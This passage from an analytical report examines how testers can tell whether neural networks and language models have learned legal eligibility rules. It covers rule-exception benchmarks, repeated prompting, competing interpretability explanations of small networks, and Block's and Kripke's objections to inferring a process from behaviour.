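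*HOLogicBench* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the facts in a formal version of the case, then converting them into text with a fixed template. It includes 250 changes that should alter the answer and 250 control changes that should not, and a proof-checking program confirmed that each has the intended effect. The paper states that such tests measure sensitivity to facts and do not directly identify a model's internal reasoning.

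Some tests include too few cases for each rule. The benefits questions in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) cover 50 American programmes, with one eligible and one ineligible applicant for each. A single ineligible applicant can show the effect of at most one condition, so one pair is not enough to test a benefit with several conditions.

### Complete tables and nested exceptions

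In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave models a complete table of cases for one requirement in British citizenship law. An applicant meets it by passing a test on life in the UK, by being under 18 or at least 65, or through a medical exemption or official discretion. They combined three yes-or-no facts (test, exemption and discretion) with seven ages, including 17, 18, 64 and 65, which made 56 cases.

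All four models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got every case right. Only three of the 56 applicants are ineligible, so a model that ignored the upper age limit would still have scored 96.4%. A perfect score is therefore much more informative than one slightly below 100%. The perfect scores also show that the models placed both age limits correctly, because the table includes ages on both sides of each limit.

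Rules with exceptions to exceptions were harder. The researchers wrote a fictional law on certifying spacecraft crews, with three levels of exceptions, and an insurance policy with five. The policy normally excludes damage caused by gaining access to a defective part. For projects worth at least £100 million, it covers this damage unless the defect is in the design, and from £500 million it covers design defects too. The table gives the number of correct answers in 2026.

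| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, April | Harder insurance cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | not retested | 74 of 74 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | 74 of 74 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | 72 of 74 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 of 68 | 74 of 74 | 18 of 20 |

In March, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused a claim for a design defect on a £500 million project but accepted the same claim at £800 million, so it applied the exception but set the limit too high. By April it no longer made this error. Claude Opus 4.7 made a mistake at £499 million in the harder set. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also wrongly accepted a claim on a £200 million project. The project was large enough for the extra cover, but an earlier condition excluded the damage. GPT-5.4 got all 20 cases right when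 the researchers set it to reason before answering.

More explicit instructions did not reliably help. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption in the spacecraft law separately, it wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven. But it also wrongly accepted 20, including some with 499 flight hours where the law required 500. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product that runs rules as ordinary code. They chose the harder cases to provoke errors. An immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship cases, but no insurance professional checked the insurance ones. The results still support the limited conclusion that, by spring 2026, leading models applied a short eligibility rule without error and made occasional mistakes where several exceptions interacted.

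### Applying a stated rule and learning an unstated one

Bench-Capon's networks had to learn the rule from decided cases, whereas a prompt that states the rule tests only whether the model can apply it. If the model makes an error on a condition stated in the prompt, the cause cannot be a shortage of cases in which that condition decides the outcome. The model may have misread the condition, combined it wrongly with others, or relied on a version of the law it learned in training.

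A tester can check for the last of these by changing the rule. If the prompt sets the age limit at 57 instead of 60, the turning point in a plot of the model's answers should move to 57. If it stays at 60, the model is not using the stated limit.

To apply even a single threshold, a model must decide whether the case meets the condition and then choose the corresponding answer. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports that these two steps are separable inside Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, so an error on a probe could come from either. The experiments did not cover rules that combine several conditions.

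In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a language model has to find out which objects switch on a device and whether the device needs all of them, any of them or exactly one. An answer counts as correct only if both the objects and the rule are right. For example, a model fails if it names the right two objects but says that either is enough when the device needs both.

### Wording, repetition and familiar questions

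A small network receives each case in only one form, but a language model can be given the same case in many different wordings, so a tester needs to try several. *LexFlip* (2026) tests measures of legal meaning by making small edits in French, such as replacing "must" with "may". It acknowledges that a tester must also compare each edit with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning the same, to show that the change in meaning caused the different result.

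Steging and colleagues trained 50 small networks and averaged their outputs, but a tester usually has only one copy of a large language model. The tester can instead run the same prompt many times, since the model's output is normally partly random and its answers can vary. The share of yes answers then replaces the mean output. This share describes only that one model, whereas an average over 50 networks describes what the training procedure tends to produce.

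Repeating a test can show whether an error is consistent or occasional. Simpson and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven spacecraft cases it had failed in March, and it was wrong all 70 times. If the chance of a correct answer was the same on every run, that chance was below 4.2% with 95% confidence. Most of these errors had disappeared by April, although the model's name had not changed. A company can alter the model behind a name, whereas a trained network of Bench-Capon's kind keeps its weights, so anyone testing a language model has to record the date and repeat the test later.

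Testers need to vary the wording and repeat each prompt in the same experiment. In the witness puzzles, models often changed their answers to the same arrangement when the names and statements changed. The researchers did not repeat individual prompts, so they could not tell whether the wording or chance was responsible. If a model answers yes to half of 100 prompts, it may always answer yes to half of the wordings, or it may answer yes to each wording half the time. Both cases give the same average, as the sharp and gradual networks did.

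A model may also have seen published questions and their answers during training. Steging and colleagues generate new puzzles for this reason, and the fictional spacecraft law has no real counterpart that a model could remember. New names and statements prevent a model from recalling particular answers, but it can still learn a pattern that all the puzzles share. A model trained on enough linear chains could learn to count the witnesses. Changing the names wouldn't reveal this, so the tester would have to change the structure, for example by adding a second accuser.

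## Networks that give the same answers by different means

After training on every row of the tort law table, all 50 networks with one hidden layer were right on all 1,024 rows. It seems natural to conclude that they had learned the rationale. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The probes cover the rule, so any departure from it would change at least one answer.
2. The network's answers match those of the rule on every probe.
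3. A network whose answers match those of the rule decides by that rule.

A tester can run the network to check whether its answers match the rule's. Whether the probes cover the rule depends on the number of possible cases. The probes for tort law cover it, but those for Article 6 left most combinations untested. It is harder to justify concluding from matching answers that the network decides by the rule, because once every answer matches, further probes add no evidence.

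Whether the argument needs that step depends on what "learned the rationale" means. It can mean that the network agrees with the rule on all relevant cases. Passing the probes supports this claim, and testing every case settles it. It can also mean that the network reaches its answers by following the rule internally, for example by working out whether an act was imputable and combining the result with the other conditions. Probes cannot establish this because they record only the network's answers.

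The definition of a rationale as a structure that "can justify" a decision fits the weaker meaning. If a network's answers match the tort law rule in every case, the rule can justify each of them, however the network computes them. But Steging and colleagues also ask how well their networks could "internalize the notions of unlawfulness and imputability", which suggests the stronger meaning.

### Requirements for an award and grounds for refusal

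The same rule can take several forms, so it is unclear what it would mean for a process to follow it. Johnston and Governatori trained their program on the pensioners' benefit and obtained two such forms. The program writes its rules in defeasible logic, in which a stronger rule can override a weaker one. In their example from criminal law, evidence of guilt overrides the presumption of innocence, and an alibi overrides that evidence.

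The program's weakest rule awarded the benefit to everyone. Stronger rules refused applicants who were not the patient's spouse, were absent from the UK, were under 60, had more than £3,000 or failed part of the distance condition. Johnston and Governatori then set the program to choose the more sceptical of two equally accurate rules. The resulting rules refused everyone by default and awarded the benefit to spouses who were in the UK, were at least 60 and had no more than £3,000, with distance as an exception. Both sets of rules were 99.8% accurate.

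Neither version matches the truth table of the benefit, since both omit the contributions condition, but they match each other. (As printed, both refuse the spouses of in-patients who live a short distance away, which reverses the original condition. This must be a slip in labelling, because such a rule would refuse about half of all eligible applicants.)

A smaller example with two conditions shows how the forms are related. Let S mean that the applicant is the patient's spouse and U that she is in the UK. One form awards the benefit if S ∧ U, and the other awards it unless ¬S ∨ ¬U. They are logically equivalent because S ∧ U = ¬(¬S ∨ ¬U). The table also includes cases in which a fact is unknown, under the assumption, as in defeasible logic, that a rule applies only when its conditions are known to hold.

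| Spouse | In the UK | Award only if both requirements are shown | Award unless a ground for refusal is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | award | award |
| yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | refuse | refuse |
| yes | unknown | refuse | award |
| unknown | yes | refuse | award |
| unknown | unknown | refuse | award |
| no | unknown | refuse | refuse |

The first four rows are the ordinary truth table, where the two forms agree. The forms disagree when a fact is missing and nothing else rules the applicant out. If the records do not show whether she was abroad, she must prove under one form that she was in the UK, while under the other the benefits office must prove that she was not.

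The two forms justify a decision differently even when all the facts are known. An official using the first has to show that the applicant meets every requirement, while one using the second only has to find no reason to refuse. Steging and colleagues suggest in their description of the data sets that looking for a reason to withhold the benefit may be the better approach.

A tester could try to find out which form a network resembles by entering 0.5 for one condition, as the researchers did for missing facts in the Article 6 experiment. The tester would keep all the other conditions satisfied and see whether the network still makes an award. But if the network was trained only on complete cases, the result would depend on where its weights happened to end up. When every fact is known, no probe can distinguish the two forms.

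### Two ways to add on a clock

Trained networks can also differ in how they calculate the same function. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small networks that learned to add as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually represented the numbers as points on a circle, but used those points in different ways.

Some networks added the two angles, as a clock hand does. Zhong and colleagues call this method Clock. Others took the midpoint between the two points and found which slice of the circle it lay in, a method they call Pizza. Each method gives every possible answer c a score, and the highest score wins:

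Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The numbers to be added are a and b, and w is a constant that sets the spacing of the points. The extra factor in Pizza is the same for every c, so both scores are highest for the correct sum. The factor is close to 0 when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is then near the centre, where the slices meet and are hard to tell apart. Using several circles with different spacings compensated for this in the networks.

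The scores behind a network's final answers show which method it uses, though the answers themselves do not. In a Pizza network, the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b, and in a Clock network it does not. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the distinction by leaving each network with only three of its circles. A Clock network still got every sum right, while a Pizza network got 91.4% right. A tester can therefore learn something about the process from outputs before the cut-off, but only if they know which processes to compare and how their outputs would differ.

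McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, dispute that the two methods are fundamentally different. They found that in both kinds of network, each node responds to a group of possible answers that includes the correct one, and the network combines many such groups to identify the correct answer. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10.

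McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search procedure but store their data differently. Zhong and colleagues' measurements remain valid, since the networks do calculate different intermediate values. Whether the networks therefore carry out different processes depends on how detailed the description is. The same question arises for a network said to decide by the pensioners' benefit rule, because someone has to specify which intermediate steps are part of the rule.

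### Many explanations for one small network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm a network uses from its weights and the activations, or outputs, of its nodes. Its aim is to provide evidence about process, which probes cannot supply. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained networks on logic functions of two inputs and kept the networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

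Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three nodes each. It has 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep some of them and delete the rest. Explaining such a network means identifying an algorithm and where in the network each step takes place. The researchers searched for explanations both by starting with the algorithm and by starting with the location.

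They first ran every possible part of the network, called a circuit, on its own and found 85 that still computed exclusive-or perfectly. For each node in these circuits, they looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. A gate fits if a cut-off on the node's activation separates the inputs for which the gate outputs true from those for which it outputs false. The circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in total.

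The researchers also worked in the opposite order, starting with a formula for exclusive-or and looking for nodes that could hold its intermediate results. They tested each candidate location by running the network on one input, copying the activations at that location and pasting them into a run on another input. If the location holds the intermediate result, the output should change exactly as the formula predicts. Two formulas passed this test for every pair of inputs, at 159 locations altogether.

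The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two nodes each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for one formula. These counts are too low because the researchers had to skip the larger circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

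### How different the explanations are

Many of these explanations differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in another exclusive-or network. In the first two, the last hidden layer computes the same two statements. P is true if the inputs match, and Q is true unless both inputs are true. These two interpretations differ only at the output node, which computes "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other. The table was worked out for this report from the published gates.

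| Inputs | P | Q | Not P | Q and not P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither true | true | true | false | false |
| exactly one true | false | true | true | true |
| both true | true | false | false | false |
| (no input produces this) | false | false | true | false |

The two gates give different results only when P and Q are both false, which never happens in normal use. Researchers therefore can't distinguish them by observing the circuit on every input, but they can by changing its activations. For example, they can run the circuit with both inputs true, which makes Q false, and replace P's activation with the one from a run with exactly one true input, where P is false. With P and Q both false, the output shows which gate describes the node better.

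The high counts of interpretations are therefore partly due to a weak test. But the stronger test, which does change activations, also left more than one explanation. Of the 56 formulas for exclusive-or that the researchers tried on this network, four passed. Two of these were "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". They are related in the same way as the two forms of the benefit rule, and a critic could call them one explanation with the labels "true" and "false" swapped at the intermediate steps.

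The other 52 formulas failed. All 56 have the same truth table, so no probe of the network's answers could have distinguished them. Examining the inside of the network ruled out most of the candidates, but four remain.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Several may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network, but they think the field needs stricter criteria if the goal is to understand it. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, with a justification for anything left out, or testing it against several criteria at once. They also accept that there may be no unique explanation, just as classical mechanics has two formulations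 that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

### Later work on larger models

Toy networks might be unusual, and Méloux and colleagues asked whether the problem persists in larger ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model was given a sequence of words followed by a repeat of its beginning, and had to predict the next word by copying it from earlier in the sequence. They used common words in some tests and rarer ones in others, and extracted 75 circuits in all.

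Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the circuits for common and rare words all carried out the same computation, although their connections differed. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

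This result supports one of Méloux and colleagues' points, since even in a real language model, the circuit a search finds is not the only one. But it weakens another, because circuits that look different may not be competing explanations of how the model works.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of 12 nodes in three language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is Simba and whose final answer is Scar. Copying the activations of the 12 nodes from a question about the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28, either of two subsets with no nodes in common was enough to change the preference. A researcher who found only one of those subsets might wrongly conclude that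 the model depended on it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any mathematical function to translate activations into the algorithm's steps. In one experiment, the team perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to models with random weights, which could not do the task. Allowing only linear translations avoids this problem but can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly.

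The choice of method matters most when somebody relies on the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from Méloux and colleagues' finding and examines what happens when an organisation files such an explanation as evidence. It cites a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found both partly correct. For a benefits office, an account of how a network works internally therefore needs the same scrutiny as the network's test scores, including a statement of which other accounts would have passed.

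### The lookup-table objection

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave a general argument against inferring a process from behaviour. He held that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. It could talk as well as an intelligent person, but Block argued that the only intelligence involved is that of the people who wrote the conversations.

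The same argument applies to the tort law rule. A table listing the correct answer for each of the 1,024 cases would pass every possible probe, but looking up an answer doesn't involve working out whether an act was unlawful or who was at fault. The justification for each answer comes from whoever used the rule to fill in the table.

The best reply for trained networks is that they are too small to store every answer separately. By this report's calculation, the twelve relevant features of the pensioners' benefit allow about 52 billion different applicants. A table of arbitrary answers would need one bit of memory for each. Bench-Capon's smallest network has 793 weights and biases, which take up about 50,000 bits at the usual precision, or about a millionth of the table's size. If such a network answers correctly across the whole range, it must be using regularities in the rule. Block could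 accept this, because he claimed only that a machine that answers from a table is possible in principle.

The reply rules out a table for the benefit but does not show which regularities the network uses, and the 1993 networks that ignored age were just as small. It is also weaker for tort law, because the 145 weights and biases of the smallest network take up more memory than 1,024 yes-or-no answers. The objection, in turn, is weaker for a very small rule, because someone who has memorised the four rows of exclusive-or and looks up the right one each time has arguably learned all there is to know about it.

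### The argument that finitely many cases fit many rules

Saul Kripke raised a different doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their past answers fit addition, but they also fit an invented function, "quus", which equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that this person meant addition all along, so that their answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5.

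In the generated data for the pensioners' benefit, distances run from 0 to 100 miles, so a rule that matched the real one but also refused everyone living more than 100 miles away would give the same answer in every generated case. A tester can run the network at 150 miles to check for this, but any finite list of tests is consistent with rules that differ somewhere else.

One response is to prefer the simplest rule that fits. Johnston and Governatori showed that any consistent collection of cases can be described by at least one set of rules, and perhaps by many. They looked for a small set, since it should predict new cases better and be easier for an expert to check. This is sensible for prediction, but the rules they found for the benefit were simpler than the true ones because they lacked a condition. Kripke objected more fundamentally that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses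 only if there is already a fact for them to be about.

Another response is that the missing fact is how the person would answer sums they have never tried. Kripke replied that people can deal with only a limited range of numbers and make mistakes, so what they would answer may differ from what they should answer.

The point about limits has less force for a network, because its weights determine an output for every input the computer can represent, including untested ones. If the rule has finitely many cases, as in tort law, testing them all leaves no case on which two rules could disagree. Such exhaustive testing is the best reply to the finite-cases argument, and it settles whether the network agrees with the rule.

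The point about mistakes still applies to claims about the network's process. A network that accepts women from the age of 55 could be applying a limit of 60 badly or a limit of 55 perfectly, and its weights include no statement of the rule it is supposed to follow. A tester checking only whether the network agrees with the benefit rule can ignore this ambiguity, because the written rule is the standard.

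### Why a failed probe is stronger evidence than a passed one

A wrong answer proves that a network does not agree with the rule in every case, but a right answer excludes only the rules that would have given a different answer in that case. Two yes-or-no inputs allow 16 different truth tables, and each row the network passes halves the number that remain, so two are left after three rows. If the rule being tested is exclusive-or and the untested row is the one with both inputs true, the two remaining tables are exclusive-or and ordinary "or".

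With more inputs, a long series of passes can leave even more uncertainty. Suppose a tester checks every row of the tort law table except the 16 that only imputability decides, and the network passes every check. The results still fit 2¹⁶ = 65,536 truth tables, including one that ignores imputability.

Passing a test is good evidence that a network has learned a rule only if a network that hadn't learned it would have failed. Accepting an applicant who meets every condition is weak evidence, because a network that accepts everyone would do the same. Refusing an applicant who fails only on age is much better evidence that the network uses age. But the network may be relying on something correlated with age in the test cases, so the tester has to vary age alone.

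A failed test is conclusive only if the expected answer is correct. A Dutch court may order compensation even where the formula for tort law gives none, for example when a violation of unwritten law makes up for an unmet purpose condition. A network whose answer differed from the formula's in such a case would be right about the law. With a language model, the tester also has to repeat the prompt, because a single wrong answer may be due to chance.

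Nor does a fail prove that the network's process has nothing to do with the rule. An official who knows the rule perfectly well can still add up the contributions wrongly. In the same way, a network might combine all six conditions correctly but place one limit in the wrong place. A fail on the age probe has several possible causes, and the tester needs further tests to tell them apart:

| Possible cause | Further test | Result that would support it |
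|---|---|---|
| The network does not use age | Vary age in many kinds of applicants, including those who fail other conditions | The output never changes |
| The age limit is wrong | Plot the output for every age | The output jumps at the wrong age |
| Other features outweigh age | Vary capital and contributions among applicants who are too young | The network refuses some and accepts others |
| The cases are too unfamiliar | Compare unusual applicants with realistic ones, including some of each who qualify | The errors occur mainly among unusual applicants, including those who qualify |

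SHAP results for the 2021 replication suggest that the first explanation was wrong for some networks, since age affected their outputs even though they did badly on the age probe.

When a network misjudges a case, unfamiliarity with that kind of case is the hardest explanation to distinguish from a missing condition. A network that wrongly accepts a five-year-old may still judge a 63-year-old man correctly, so the tester has to try both. But even realistic applicants who fail only on age are rare in training data where ineligible applicants usually fail many conditions. The network may then miss the age condition for the same reason that the probe is unfamiliar, and adding such applicants to the training set remedies both.
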